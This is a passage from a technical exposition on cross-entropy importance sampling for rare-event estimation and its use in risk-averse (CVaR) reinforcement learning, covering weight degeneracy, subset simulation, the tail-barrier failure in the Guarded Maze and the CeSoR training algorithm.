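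Cao and Choe (2018), in *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models*, choose the number of mixture components with a criterion that limits the mixture's complexity. The kernel methods of Botev, Kroese and Taimre are even more flexible and build the sampling distribution from many small pieces. The drawback of flexibility is that there is more to estimate from the same elite samples. Geyer, Papaioannou and Straub (2019), in *Cross entropy-based importance sampling using Gaussian densities revisited*, found in a comparison on reliability problems that a single normal distribution did better than a normal mixture, and that neither was suitable for high-dimensional problems.

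*Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo* (Miller, Corcoran and Schneider, 2021) uses a population of normal distributions instead of fitting a mixture. The method updates each distribution from its own samples, but divides by the average density of the whole population when it computes the weights. Samples far from the other distributions therefore get larger weights, which tends to spread the population out. In one test, 16 distributions estimated the chance that a stray object passes within 50 metres of either of two satellites. The result was 1.13 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.11 × 10⁻⁴ from a million crude Monte Carlo samples. The crude estimate has a relative error of about 9%, so the agreement is reassuring but not a precise test.

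None of these methods can fit a component to a region that no sample has reached.

### Too many random inputs

Suppose the sampler shifts the mean of each of d independent standard normal inputs by δ. The logarithm of the weight is then normal with mean −dδ²/2 and variance dδ², which gives

average of w² = exp(dδ²)

For d = 100 and δ = 0.5, this is e²⁵ ≈ 7 × 10¹⁰. The average weight is still 1, but a typical weight is only about 4 × 10⁻⁶, because a few very rare samples have very large weights. This is called weight degeneracy. Capping the largest weights, a common step in training, reduces the variance but biases the estimate.

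Whether degeneracy ruins an estimate depends on the event. For example, the shift of 0.5 works very well when the event is that the 100 inputs add up to at least 50, which has probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The weight depends only on the sum and falls as the sum rises, so the enormous weights all belong to samples outside the event. No sample in the event has a weight above e⁻¹²·⁵, and 57,000 samples are enough for a relative error of 1%.

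Shifts in inputs that have nothing to do with the event are much more damaging. They multiply the average of w² over the event by the exponential of the sum of their squares, and sampling error in the cross-entropy update produces them. With n equally weighted elite samples, the fitted mean of an irrelevant input is typically off by 1/√n, so d irrelevant inputs multiply the average of w² by about exp(d/n). With 100 elite samples, this factor is 2.7 for 100 irrelevant inputs and about 22,000 for 1,000. Unequal weights make the errors larger, because n unequally weighted samples carry less information than n equally weighted ones.

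Fitting the covariances between inputs takes many more samples. For 100 inputs there are 5,050 variances and covariances, and any fit to 100 or fewer elite samples has zero variance in at least one direction, which violates the coverage condition. Miller and colleagues keep the previous covariance matrix when this happens, and they update only the means during the first half of the rounds. With these precautions, their method worked on a problem with up to 50 inputs, using 20,000 samples in each of 32 rounds. They found the high-dimensional examples very challenging without the delayed covariance updates.

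Normal samplers have another difficulty in high dimensions, where a sample's distance from the origin hardly varies. With 100 standard normal inputs, the distance is about 10, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A sampler whose spread is slightly wrong therefore draws most of its samples at distances that rarely occur under the real distribution. Papaioannou, Geyer and Straub addressed this in 2019 with a mixture whose components model direction and distance separately.

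Generated text is an extreme case because the weight of a sequence is the product of one factor for each token, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. Yang and colleagues tried the weighted cross-entropy method as a baseline for making rare tokens more common. After training, two of the target tokens, "atten" and "iminary", each appeared only once in 64,000 new samples.

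*Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) builds its sampler from a single key point of the failure region, called the instanton, and the region's shape near that point, instead of fitting a distribution to elite samples. The method is intended for high-dimensional problems where every simulation requires solving a computationally demanding physical model. It relies on failures near the instanton to represent the whole event, so separate failure regions remain a problem.

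### Tails that are too light or too heavy

*Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (Huang, 2013) advises choosing a sampler whose tails are no lighter than those of the real distribution, so that the weights stay bounded. The cross-entropy update can easily break this rule. If the real variance is 1, a normal sampler with a variance of one half or less gives an estimate with infinite variance for any event that extends to infinity. For the one-sided event X ≥ 4, an update that fits both mean and variance gives a mean of 4.23 and a variance of 0.047. The estimate therefore has infinite variance, even though the sampler's divergence from g* is finite and as small as a normal distribution allows.

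This sampler works well in practice. A run of 100,000 samples misses only values above about 5.1, which make up roughly 0.5% of the event, so the estimate is usually within about 1% of the truth. By contrast, N(4, 1) has a finite variance for the two-sided event but is useless. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) restrict the final mixture so that its variance is finite. They note that this alone doesn't guarantee a stable estimate from a fixed number of samples, so they search for the failure regions before refining the mixture. They report better efficiency and robustness than several rivals, including the adaptive cross-entropy method.

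Heavy-tailed inputs cause a different problem. Take ten independent variables X₁, …, X₁₀ with P(Xᵢ > x) = 1/x for x ≥ 1. The probability that their sum exceeds 10,010 is about 0.001, almost exactly ten times the probability that one particular variable exceeds 10,010. A large sum nearly always comes from one enormous value and nine ordinary ones. Shifting or stretching all ten distributions fits this pattern poorly because it makes every variable large at once. *Fitting mixture importance sampling distributions via improved cross-entropy* (Brereton, Chan and Kroese, 2011) also warns that exponential twisting, a standard way of shifting distributions, can perform very badly for some rare events.

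Botev, Ridder and Rojas-Nandayapa (2013), in *Semiparametric Cross Entropy for Rare-Event Simulation*, drop the fixed family and require only that the sampler draw the inputs independently. They prove that the best such sampler draws each input from its marginal distribution under g*. With this sampler, each variable in the example above is enormous about one time in ten and ordinary otherwise. To estimate the marginal distributions, they draw samples from g* with a Markov chain, as in the ten-activity project of the previous section, and average each input's conditional density given the others over those samples.

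Drawing the variables independently still wastes samples. If each of ten variables is enormous one time in ten, about 35% of draws contain no enormous value. Botev and colleagues avoid this by drawing the last variable from its exact distribution given the other nine and the event. For sums of ten variables from another heavy-tailed distribution, the Weibull, their method took between 3.7 and 87,000 times less computing time than a specialised estimator to reach the same accuracy. Part of this gain comes from an exact formula for the probability that a single variable exceeds the threshold, which leaves only the remainder to simulate. The method also needs formulas for the conditional distributions, which are not available for a black-box simulator.

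### Randomness that the analyst cannot set

In many simulators, the analyst controls only some of the random variables. The wind-turbine simulator of Cao and Choe uses over eight million random variables to generate the wind in each run, and the same conditions can lead to failure in one run and not in the next. Let s(x) be the probability of failure under conditions x. The cross-entropy update then moves the sampling density toward one proportional to f(x; φ0)s(x), the distribution of conditions among failures. With one run per condition, however, sampling in proportion to f(x; φ0)√s(x) gives the lowest variance.

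In the icy-road example, suppose that ice still occurs in one episode in 1,000 and 1% of icy episodes end in a crash, but one dry episode in a million also ends in a crash. About 91% of crashes then happen on ice, so an exact cross-entropy update simulates ice in 91% of episodes. The few dry episodes now have weights of about 11, and the variance exactly equals that of crude Monte Carlo. The two variances are equal whenever every condition carries some risk of failure. The square-root rule simulates ice in only 9% of episodes and needs about nine times fewer samples. Cao and Choe fit their mixture to a density with this square-root correction, which also accounts for several runs under the same conditions.

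### Too few elite samples

Even with a suitable family of distributions, the estimate goes wrong if the updates are too noisy. With N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, every parameter is estimated from 100 elite samples, and a few samples with large weights can dominate the result. Wang and Zhou recommend a few hundred elite samples per region. They also never let a threshold fall from one round to the next.

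When an input has only a few possible values, sampling noise can permanently exclude a cause of failure. If a broken component appears in 1% of the event samples, a batch of 100 equally weighted elite samples misses it 37% of the time, and the update then sets the probability of that component being broken to zero. *Bayesian improved cross entropy method with categorical mixture models* (Chan, Papaioannou and Straub, 2023) adds a prior to the update to reduce this overfitting. The prior works much like adding imaginary samples, so it also pulls the fit away from the data.

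The improved cross-entropy method of Papaioannou, Geyer and Straub uses the whole batch instead of an elite. It replaces the all-or-nothing indicator with the smooth function

h(x) = Φ((S(x) − γ)/σ)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 1, a sample that falls short of the threshold by 1 counts for 0.16 instead of 0, but with σ = 0.1 it counts for practically nothing. The algorithm lowers σ each round, so h approaches the indicator. It chooses each new σ so that the weights vary by a preset amount. If their standard deviation is four times their mean, for example, the effective sample size is about 59 out of 1,000.

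Smoothing helps only if the score shows how close a sample came to failing. If a simulator reports only success or failure, the method cannot give near-failures partial credit or raise an intermediate threshold.

### The safe cross-entropy sampler

The improved method still needs a fixed number of components, and its light-tailed components are slow to reach very rare events. Gao and Karniadakis address both problems in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*. Their algorithm starts with 20 components and gradually removes redundant ones by adding a penalty to the update. It draws all first-round samples from a heavy-tailed distribution, which makes distant failures easier to find, then draws a growing share from the light-tailed mixture as σ falls.

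They compared this sampler with the improved method on five problems, using 1,000 samples per round and 50 repetitions. For the rarest event they tabulated in each problem, the table gives the error of the average estimate followed by the spread of the individual estimates, both as percentages.

| Problem | Safe sampler | Improved method, fewer components | Improved method, more components |
|---|---|---|---|
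| Four failure regions, 2 inputs | 1.5 / 9 | 3.7 / 12 | 58 / 100 |
| Three failure regions, 2 inputs | 8.4 / 15 | 24 / 7 | 31 / 32 |
| Two opposite regions, 2 inputs | 0.01 / 6 | 23 / 32 | 24 / 33 |
| Structure in an earthquake, 10 inputs | 0.01 / 16 | 2.8 / 18 | 9.9 / 40 |
| Heat conduction, 10 inputs | 0.6 / 4 | 1.3 / 4 | 9.2 / 30 |

In the three-region problem, the improved method with three components has the smallest spread in its row but is 24% off. It misses the third region in much the same way in every repetition, so the estimates are close to each other but wrong. The two errors of 0.01% are partly luck, because an average of 50 estimates with a spread of 16% is uncertain by about 2%.

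The safe sampler also needed fewer rounds. In the four-region problem, for example, it needed 3.3 instead of 7.5 or 11.7. But Gao and Karniadakis tested it with at most 20 inputs and compared it only with the improved method. They acknowledge that the heavy-tailed part offers little benefit in high dimensions.

The heavy-tailed part has also disappeared by the last round, so it helps find failure regions but doesn't protect the final estimate. A permanent safeguard is to draw a fixed share ε of the final samples from the real distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/ε, and the variance is at most about 1/ε times that of crude Monte Carlo. These limits don't restore efficiency. If we estimate the probability that |X| ≥ 4 with 10% of the samples from the real distribution and the rest from N(4, 1), a run of 100,000 samples still has a 73% chance of drawing none from the left tail.

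### Subset simulation

The main rival for estimation needs neither a parametric family nor importance weights. Subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001, belongs to a group of techniques known as splitting. It writes the small probability as a product of larger ones:

P(S ≥ γ) = P(S ≥ γ₁) × P(S ≥ γ₂ | S ≥ γ₁) × … × P(S ≥ γ | S ≥ γ_m)

The algorithm draws, say, 1,000 samples from the real distribution and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. It starts a Markov chain from each of the 100, making small random changes and rejecting any that would take the score below the current threshold. Once the chains have refilled the population to 1,000, the algorithm raises the threshold and repeats. Five levels with a probability of 0.1 each give p = 10⁻⁵. If the samples within each level were independent, the relative error would be about √(5 × 9/1,000) = 21%, and reducing it to 1% would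 take about 2.25 million samples in total, compared with a billion for crude Monte Carlo. The chains produce correlated samples, so the algorithm needs more than 2.25 million in practice.

For |X| ≥ 4, the first 100 survivors lie beyond ±1.64, with about 50 on each side. Both groups can then move outwards, because subset simulation doesn't have to represent them with a single mean. It can still miss a region that appears only at a high threshold, far from all the survivors. Like the cross-entropy method, it needs an informative score. It also needs access to the simulator's random inputs, because it has to replay a near-crash with slightly altered conditions. Cao and Choe therefore group it with the methods that don't treat the simulator as a black box.

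Subset simulation produces an estimate and a set of failed samples. The cross-entropy method also produces a distribution that can generate new independent samples at any time, and a training algorithm needs such samples for every batch.

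## Why does training on the worst episodes fail?

An algorithm that trains an agent on its worst episodes computes its gradient from those episodes alone. Each batch contains few of them, so learning is slow. Learning can also stop completely, as it does in the example below even though the agent succeeds in up to half of its episodes. From here on, the extreme samples are the lowest returns, not the highest scores.

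### The CVaR policy gradient

Tamar and colleagues call their standard version of the method GCVaR. In each training step, the agent runs N episodes. The algorithm sorts their returns and takes the one in position αN, counting from the lowest, as its estimate q̂ of the α-quantile. It then estimates how CVaR changes with the policy parameters θ:

gradient ≈ (1/(αN)) Σᵢ wᵢ · 1{Rᵢ ≤ q̂} · (Rᵢ − q̂) · Σₜ ∇ ln π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ; θ)

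- The indicator 1{Rᵢ ≤ q̂} keeps the worst α share of the batch and drops the rest.
- The sum over t runs through the actions a that the agent took in the states s of episode i. It gives the direction in which θ would have to move to make those actions more probable.
- The factor Rᵢ − q̂ is never positive. It therefore reverses that direction, and the further an episode falls below the quantile, the harder it pushes.
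- The importance weight wᵢ is 1 for an episode from the original distribution.
- Dividing by αN turns the sum into an average over the worst episodes.

GCVaR therefore only discourages actions. An action from a good episode becomes more probable only as a side effect of the alternatives becoming less probable.

The subtraction of q̂ looks like a common trick from ordinary policy gradients, where the trainer may subtract any constant from the returns to reduce noise. The constant makes no difference to the average there, because the directions cancel out over all episodes. They don't cancel out over the worst 5%, so only one constant gives the right answer. To see which, write f(r; θ) for the density of the returns and q for their true α-quantile:

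CVaR = (1/α) ∫ r f(r; θ) dr, over all r up to q

A change in θ alters this integral in two ways. It changes the density below q, and it moves q itself:

∂CVaR/∂θ = (1/α) [ ∫ r (∂f/∂θ) dr + q f(q; θ) (∂q/∂θ) ]

The share of episodes below q is α for every θ, so its derivative is zero:

∫ (∂f/∂θ) dr + f(q; θ) (∂q/∂θ) = 0

Using the second equation to eliminate ∂q/∂θ from the first gives

∂CVaR/∂θ = (1/α) ∫ (r − q) (∂f/∂θ) dr

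The quantile thus accounts for the moving boundary of the worst share. Tamar and colleagues illustrate what happens without it. Let the return be normal with mean θ and variance 1, and let α be 50%. Raising θ by 1 raises CVaR by 1, so the correct gradient is 1. Without the subtraction, the estimate averages about 1 − 0.8θ. At θ = 10 that is −7, and training would make the returns worse. (Tamar and colleagues print the θ term with the opposite sign, which moves the trouble to negative θ but doesn't affect their point.)

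Because q̂ is an estimate, the gradient has a small bias, which shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. Tamar and colleagues prove that training still converges to a local optimum if the batches grow over time, however slowly, and the step sizes shrink suitably. Their proof also relies on the important assumption that returns vary continuously.

### Nineteen episodes out of 400

With α = 5% and 400 episodes per batch, q̂ is the 20th-lowest return. The 380 episodes with higher returns are used only to locate q̂. The episode with the 20th-lowest return contributes nothing to the update because its return equals q̂, so only 19 episodes determine the update, or three at α = 1%.

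Training on only the worst episodes leaves few samples for estimating the gradient, so the estimate is noisy. Tamar and colleagues tested a remedy on Tetris with α = 1% and 200 games per batch, which leaves only two games in the worst 1%. When they used importance sampling to produce bad games more often, training converged more than twice as fast.

A perfect sampler would draw episodes from the tail distribution, which is the real distribution restricted to the worst α share of episodes. This is the training counterpart of the ideal density g*. Greenberg and colleagues state in their Proposition 1 that if the quantile is known, sampling from the tail distribution multiplies the variance of the gradient estimate by at most α.

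The proof is short. Let h be what one ordinary episode contributes to the estimate:

h = (1/α) · 1{R ≤ q} · (R − q) · Σₜ ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

Its average E[h] is the true gradient g, and its variance is E[h²] − g². (With several parameters, this holds for each one separately.) Inside the worst share, the tail distribution is 1/α times as dense as the real one, so every weight is α and an episode contributes αh. Because h is zero outside the worst share, its averages under the tail distribution are 1/α times those under the real one. This gives

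average = (1/α) · E[αh] = g

variance = (1/α) · E[α²h²] − g² = αE[h²] − g² ≤ α(E[h²] − g²)

The last step holds because g² is at least αg².

At α = 5%, the variance falls by a factor of at least 20, so 400 episodes from the tail give an estimate at least as precise as 8,000 ordinary ones. According to Greenberg and colleagues, that would make up for the discarded episodes and restore the sample efficiency of ordinary policy gradients.

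Nobody can sample from the tail exactly, though. The trainer has to estimate the quantile, and if the estimate is slightly too high, the gradient includes some episodes that the sampler never produces, which violates the coverage condition. The trainer also controls only the context of an episode, while the return depends on the agent's actions too. A practical sampler can therefore aim for a gain of 1/α but will usually achieve less.

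### The Guarded Maze

Sampling the worst episodes better doesn't help if the agent can't learn anything from them. Greenberg and colleagues demonstrate this with a small navigation task, the Guarded Maze.

The agent starts at a random point in the lower-left quarter of an 8 × 8 maze and has to reach a fixed target. It sees its position and moves left, right, up or down by one unit, with some random error. It loses one point for each of the first 32 steps and earns 16 points for reaching the target. An episode ends when the agent reaches the target or after 160 steps.

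The short path to the target goes through a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard imposes a random penalty, exponentially distributed with a mean of 32 points. The agent can't tell beforehand whether a guard will be there. A longer path avoids the zone.

On average, the guard costs 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points per crossing, which is less than the extra steps on the long path. An agent that maximises its mean return should therefore take the short path. For the worst 5% of crossings, first find the amount c that the charge exceeds 5% of the time:

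0.2 × e^(−c/32) = 0.05, and therefore c = 32 ln 4 ≈ 44

An exponential charge that has already reached 44 averages another 32 on top, so the worst 5% of crossings cost about 76 points each. That changes the order of the options:

| Behaviour | Average return | Average over the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Short path | 9.6 minus the steps | about −60 minus the steps |
| Long path | 16 minus the steps | −16 or better |
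| Never reaching the target | −32 | −32 |

The long path has the best CVaR at 5%, wandering until time runs out has the second best, and the short path has the worst.

Greenberg and colleagues trained GCVaR on this maze for 250 steps of 400 episodes each. At the start, the agent's random movements took it to the target by the short path in about 70% of episodes and by the long path in about 10%. Paying a guard produced some of the lowest returns, and GCVaR correctly learned to avoid the short path. Meanwhile, the agent took the long path more often, in as much as 50% of episodes around the 15th batch.

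None of these long-path episodes entered the worst 5%. Once the agent had mostly stopped meeting guards, the worst 5% consisted of episodes that never reached the target. From about the tenth batch, the worst episodes in most batches all had the same return, −32, and the gradient was zero. By the 30th batch, about 90% of episodes reached neither the target nor the guard. In the final test, the agent's mean return and its CVaR were both −32.

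GCVaR improved its objective, since −32 is much better than what the short path gives in the worst 5% of cases. But it stopped at the second-best behaviour, even though it had run thousands of episodes of the best one.

### Why the gradient vanishes

Greenberg and colleagues call this situation a tail barrier. A policy has a tail barrier of width b if the worst fraction b of its episodes all have the same return. When b is larger than α, the quantile equals this common return. Episodes above the quantile add nothing to the sum because their indicator is zero, and episodes at the quantile add nothing because Rᵢ − q̂ is zero. No episodes lie below the quantile, so the whole sum is zero.

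The problem affects the true CVaR as well as its estimate. With a barrier of width 90%, suppose a small change to the policy means the agent reaches the target in 15% of episodes instead of 10%. The worst 5% of episodes still all return −32, so the true CVaR doesn't change. It begins to rise only when the agent fails to reach the target in fewer than 5% of episodes. Until then, the objective is flat, so its gradient can't be used to distinguish an improvement from a deterioration.

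Good episodes never enter the worst α share, so the agent does not learn from them. Greenberg and colleagues call this failure blindness to success. A method that uses only the worst episodes can normally still learn to avoid the lowest returns, as GCVaR did when it learned to avoid the guard. When there is a barrier, it cannot learn this way because the worst episodes all have the same return.

Chance could still rescue the training. If a batch happens to contain fewer than αN episodes from the barrier, q̂ lies above the common return and the gradient isn't zero. Theorem 1 of Greenberg and colleagues limits the probability of this. On average, bN episodes of a batch belong to the barrier. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample share strays from its expected value, gives

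P(fewer than αN barrier episodes in one batch) ≤ exp(−2N(b − α)²)

In any other batch the gradient is zero, the policy stays the same, and the next batch faces the same odds. Adding up the chances over n steps gives the theorem:

P(escape within n steps) ≤ n · exp(−2N(b − α)²)

Greenberg and colleagues work through a case with N = 400, α = 0.05 and a barrier of only b = 0.25. Escape would require fewer than 20 barrier episodes in a batch where the expected number is 100. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this in a single batch by exp(−2 × 400 × 0.2²) = e⁻³², or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Even over a million training steps, the probability of escape is at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. A sharper bound gives a single-batch probability below 10⁻²⁵.

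The theorem is less useful for narrow barriers. At b = 0.10, the bound for one batch is e⁻² ≈ 0.14, so the summed bound exceeds 1 after eight steps and no longer limits the probability. But a direct calculation gives only about a 2% chance that at least one of 250 batches has a nonzero gradient. One such batch yields a single update, which may not remove the barrier.

### Why the obvious remedies fail

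Adding episodes to each batch to make up for the shortage of information makes escape less likely, because N appears in the exponent with a minus sign. The share of barrier episodes in a large batch is closer to b, so the worst episodes are more likely to be all alike. This share fluctuates more in a smaller batch, but that hardly matters at a barrier width of 90%. With 40 episodes per batch, escape would require at most one barrier episode, when the expected number is 36.

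A warm start means training on the mean return first and switching to CVaR later. In the maze, this teaches the agent the short path, which has the better mean. Greenberg and colleagues tried a variant of their algorithm that starts with the mean and gradually lowers the risk level. They found that by the time the agent might have learned to avoid the guard, it had stopped trying the long path, so it had no successful alternative to learn from.

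Momentum doesn't solve the problem either. Greenberg and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that carries part of earlier gradients over into later updates, so the policy kept changing after the gradient had reached zero. But those earlier gradients had led the agent into the barrier.

Tamar and colleagues considered discrete returns a minor issue. They suggested adding an arbitrarily small amount of smooth random noise to the total reward, which makes the returns continuous, so that their theory applies. The noise restores a gradient that, on average, points away from the barrier. But the gradient's size is proportional to the noise, so with plain gradient steps, arbitrarily small noise makes learning arbitrarily slow.

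Tamar and colleagues saw no problem in their own Tetris experiment, which used α = 5% and 1,000 games per batch, even though the rewards were discrete. GCVaR lowered the average score somewhat but improved the CVaR, and the agent learned to avoid deep gaps, which score well if the right piece arrives but are dangerous otherwise. The discrete rewards probably caused no problem because Tetris scores take many different values, so the 50 worst games rarely all tie. The agent also had a warm start, which does no harm when the cautious strategy is a modification of the ordinary one rather than a different route.

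### How common is the problem?

Later work has reproduced the failure, although in similar mazes. In *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) used a maze in which the short path crosses a square with a random reward whose standard deviation is 30 points. Every other step loses the agent exactly one point. An untrained agent often reaches neither this square nor the goal, and all such episodes have the same low return. The barrier is therefore present from the start, whereas in the Guarded Maze it affected the worst 5% only after the agent had learned to avoid the guard.

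Luo and Delage (2026) repeated the test in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, using ten random seeds, α = 10% and 20 episodes per batch. The CVaR policy gradient again failed to learn a reasonable policy. Episodes last up to 100 steps, so an agent that never arrives loses about 100 points. In the worst tenth of visits to the random square, an agent loses only about 54. Even the short path would therefore have had a better CVaR in this maze than never arriving, so the agent was stuck at the worst of the three behaviours.

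The same method did learn, though slowly, in another of the paper's tasks, balancing a pole on a cart while avoiding a region with noisy rewards. It reliably stayed out of that region. Each step with the pole upright earns a point, so bad episodes differ in length and therefore in return. Every use of the CVaR policy gradient wastes episodes, but learning seems to stop completely only when a large group of failures all score the same. This is most likely in tasks that reward only success and give a fixed penalty for running out of time.

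The problem also affects methods other than policy gradients. Greenberg and colleagues trained a risk-averse version of distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the whole distribution of returns for each action, and it ended at the same −32 in the Guarded Maze.

Greenberg and colleagues trace the failure to selecting episodes by return alone. An episode can have a low return because the conditions were bad or because the agent acted badly. To learn caution in the maze, the agent needs to compare the two paths in episodes where the guard is present and imposes a large penalty. But GCVaR discards the successful episodes on the long path because their returns are high. A trainer who can set the context doesn't have to rely on returns to find the dangerous conditions, and can keep the good episodes that occur under them.

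## How does the cross-entropy method choose training episodes?

A trainer who can set the conditions of an episode still has to find out which conditions are dangerous for the current agent. Greenberg and colleagues use a cross-entropy sampler that learns this while the agent trains. Their algorithm, CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft-Risk optimisation), adds the sampler and soft risk to a CVaR policy gradient. The sampler makes dangerous conditions more common in training. Soft risk is a temporary risk level that starts at 1 and falls to α, which lets the agent learn from good episodes too. Both work with any CVaR policy gradient and any differentiable policy, such as a neural network.

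### What the trainer has to control

The context C must capture at least some of the randomness in an episode. The trainer also needs a family of distributions, with densities f(C; φ), that includes the real distribution as the case φ = φ0. In the Guarded Maze, φ consists of the probability that a guard is present and the mean payment, so φ0 = (0.2, 32). For the company that collects driving data around the clock, Greenberg and colleagues suggest the Beta family, which has two parameters and gives the uniform distribution when both equal 1.

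The choice of distribution family limits what the sampler can learn. Suppose the driving agent has all its accidents from 7 to 9 in the morning and from 4 to 6 in the afternoon. A Beta distribution cannot have two separate peaks within the day, and the one that fits these hours best peaks shortly after noon. This is the same problem as having several failure regions, and a mixture would help here too.

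The cross-entropy method does not change randomness outside the context. In the maze, this includes the random error in each movement and the agent's random choices of action. If these cause most of the bad episodes, the worst 5% have nearly the same distribution of contexts as the rest, and φ hardly changes.

The agent does not observe the context. If it could observe whether a guard was present, it could take the short path whenever that was safe, and it would never have to learn how to act without that information. The sampler does observe the contexts, but it has to infer from the returns which ones are dangerous.

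Tamar and colleagues used a separate value function for their importance sampling in Tetris. Greenberg and colleagues point out that this heuristic had no systematic way to control how pessimistic the sampling was. In CeSoR, the risk level α sets the target for how pessimistic the sampling should be.

### One training step

Training consists of M steps with N episodes each. In a share ν of every batch, called the reference episodes, the contexts come from the real distribution φ0. The sampler also starts at φ = φ0. In step m, the algorithm does the following:

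1. Draw about νN reference contexts from f(C; φ0) and the other (1−ν)N contexts from f(C; φ).
2. Give each reference context the weight w = 1 and each sampled context the weight w = f(C; φ0) / f(C; φ).
3. Run the current policy for one episode in each context and record the return R.
4. Compute the α-quantile of the reference returns and the ρ-quantile of all N returns. The higher of the two is the elite threshold q.
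5. Refit the sampler by choosing the φ that maximises Σ wᵢ · 1{Rᵢ ≤ q} · ln f(Cᵢ; φ).
6. Compute the soft risk level α′ = max(α, 1 − (1−α)m/(κM)).
7. Compute q′, the α′-quantile of the reference returns.
8. Update the policy with the CVaR policy gradient, using all N episodes with their weights, α′ as the risk level and q′ as the quantile.

(The paper writes β for the elite fraction ρ, and ρ for the schedule share κ.)

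The sampler and the policy use different thresholds. Early in training, the sampler already searches for the contexts that produce the worst fraction α of episodes, while the policy learns from nearly every episode in the batch.

### Why only the context enters the weight

The probability density of drawing the context C and then seeing a particular episode, with states s, actions a and rewards r, is

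f(C; φ) · P(s₀) · Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) · P(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, C)

Πₜ stands for a product over the time steps. The weight is this density at φ0 divided by the same density at φ. Only the first factor contains φ, so the policy and the environment's transition probabilities cancel, leaving the expression in step 2.

This cancellation makes the method practical because the context weight contains one factor for each independent context variable, however long the episode lasts. If the trainer had instead changed how the agent chooses its actions, the weight would contain one factor per action, up to 160 in the maze, and would probably degenerate.

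The update of φ follows from the same cancellation. The sampler's target is the tail distribution, which has the density above at φ0, multiplied by 1{R ≤ q}/α. As in the estimation problem, the best φ maximises the average logarithm of the sampler's density under the target. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only ln f(C; φ) in that sum depends on φ. With contexts from the sampler's present parameters φ′, it remains to maximise

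(1/α) · E[ w · 1{R ≤ q} · ln f(C; φ) ], with w = f(C; φ0) / f(C; φ′)

Step 5 comes from dropping the constant 1/α and replacing the average with a sum over the batch. It is the same weighted maximum-likelihood fit used in rare-event estimation, with contexts in place of samples.

The sampler's target is the distribution of contexts among the worst episodes, which has density f(C; φ0)s(C)/α, where s(C) is the probability that the current agent's return in context C is q or less. A context therefore becomes common in training if it is both dangerous to this agent and reasonably common in reality. At α = 5%, CeSoR targets the worst 5% of episodes as a whole and doesn't search for the rarest failures within it, so even a sampler that matched its target perfectly would produce a one-in-100,000 disaster in only one of 5,000 episodes.

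### The first updates in the maze

The Guarded Maze is simple enough that we can calculate the first updates by hand. We assume the agent crosses the guarded zone in every episode and ignore differences in the number of steps. Each batch has N = 400 episodes, of which ν = 20%, or 80, are reference episodes. The risk level is 5% and the elite fraction ρ is 20%.

In the first batch, all contexts come from φ0 and all weights are 1. The worst 5% of episodes are those with a payment above 44 points. The worst 20% include every episode with a guard, because exactly 20% of episodes have one. The ρ-quantile is the higher of the two returns, so it becomes the threshold. All of the roughly 80 elite episodes have a guard, and their mean payment is 32, so the new φ is (1, 32). In a real run, the guard probability would be somewhat below 1, because a long walk without a guard can lower the return more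 than a small payment does.

In the second batch, all 320 sampled episodes have a guard. The payments still have their original distribution, so each of these episodes has a weight of 0.2/1 = 0.2. The α-quantile of the reference returns still corresponds to a payment of 44. The worst 20% of the whole batch now begins at a payment of 46, which gives a lower return, so the α-quantile becomes the threshold. The elite episodes have payments of at least 44, with a mean of 76, and the new φ is (1, 76).

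In the third batch, about 179 of the 320 sampled episodes belong to the worst 5%, whereas the real distribution would have produced 16. Because their weights are unequal, the 179 episodes have an effective sample size of about 119. This is about seven times what the real distribution would give, compared with twenty times for a perfect tail sampler.

The worst 20% of the third batch begins at a payment of about 106. If the sampler used that as its threshold, it would keep shifting toward higher payments. The rule in step 4 prevents this by using the higher of the two returns as the threshold, which is still the α-quantile, a payment of 44. With exact weights, the update gives (1, 76) again, so the sampler stops changing.

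The method needed only two updates because a 5% event isn't very rare. The intermediate thresholds matter more at α = 1%, or when only a few contexts are dangerous.

### A target that moves

In the estimation method of Kroese and colleagues, a given sample always has the same score. The true threshold γ is also fixed, so the search can stop once the temporary threshold reaches it. In training, neither the score nor the true threshold is fixed, because the return depends on the policy.

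If the agent in the maze has learned to take the long path, a guard's presence no longer matters, and the worst 5% of episodes are those in which the agent got lost. The sampler should then go back from (1, 76) to (0.2, 32). CeSoR therefore keeps searching throughout training. It computes a new threshold and a new φ in every batch, and the threshold can rise or fall.

The sampler is always one policy update behind the agent, because step 5 fits φ to the current policy's returns and step 8 then updates the policy. This lag matters little if each update is small. The weights are correct even when the updates are large, because the algorithm fixes the sampling distribution before it draws the next batch of contexts.

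Greenberg (2022) also released the sampler as a separate software package called *Cross Entropy Method with Non-stationary Score Function*. "Non-stationary" refers to the changing returns. According to its documentation, the package repeatedly re-estimates the quantile and uses importance weights to correct for the changed sampling. The algorithm in the CeSoR paper avoids this correction by computing the α-quantile from the reference episodes alone.

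The drawback is a noisier threshold. With 80 reference episodes and α = 5%, the quantile is the fourth-lowest return. On average, about 5% of all real episodes fall below that return, but the share has a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points from batch to batch. At α = 1%, the estimate is the lowest of the 80 returns. The ρ-quantile limits the effect of this noise. The threshold can never fall below it, so at least 20% of the batch, or 80 episodes, are used to update φ, however low the reference quantile is.

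### What the reference episodes protect

At (1, 76), every episode the sampler produces has a guard, though 80% of real episodes have none. In the basic cross-entropy method, the sampler would never produce an episode without a guard again.

The reference episodes make the mistake reversible. Suppose again that the agent has learned to avoid the guard, so that the elite is in effect a random fifth of the batch. It then contains about 16 reference episodes, 3.2 with a guard and 12.8 without, and 64 sampled episodes, all with a guard and with an average weight of 0.2. The new guard probability is the weighted share of elite episodes with a guard:

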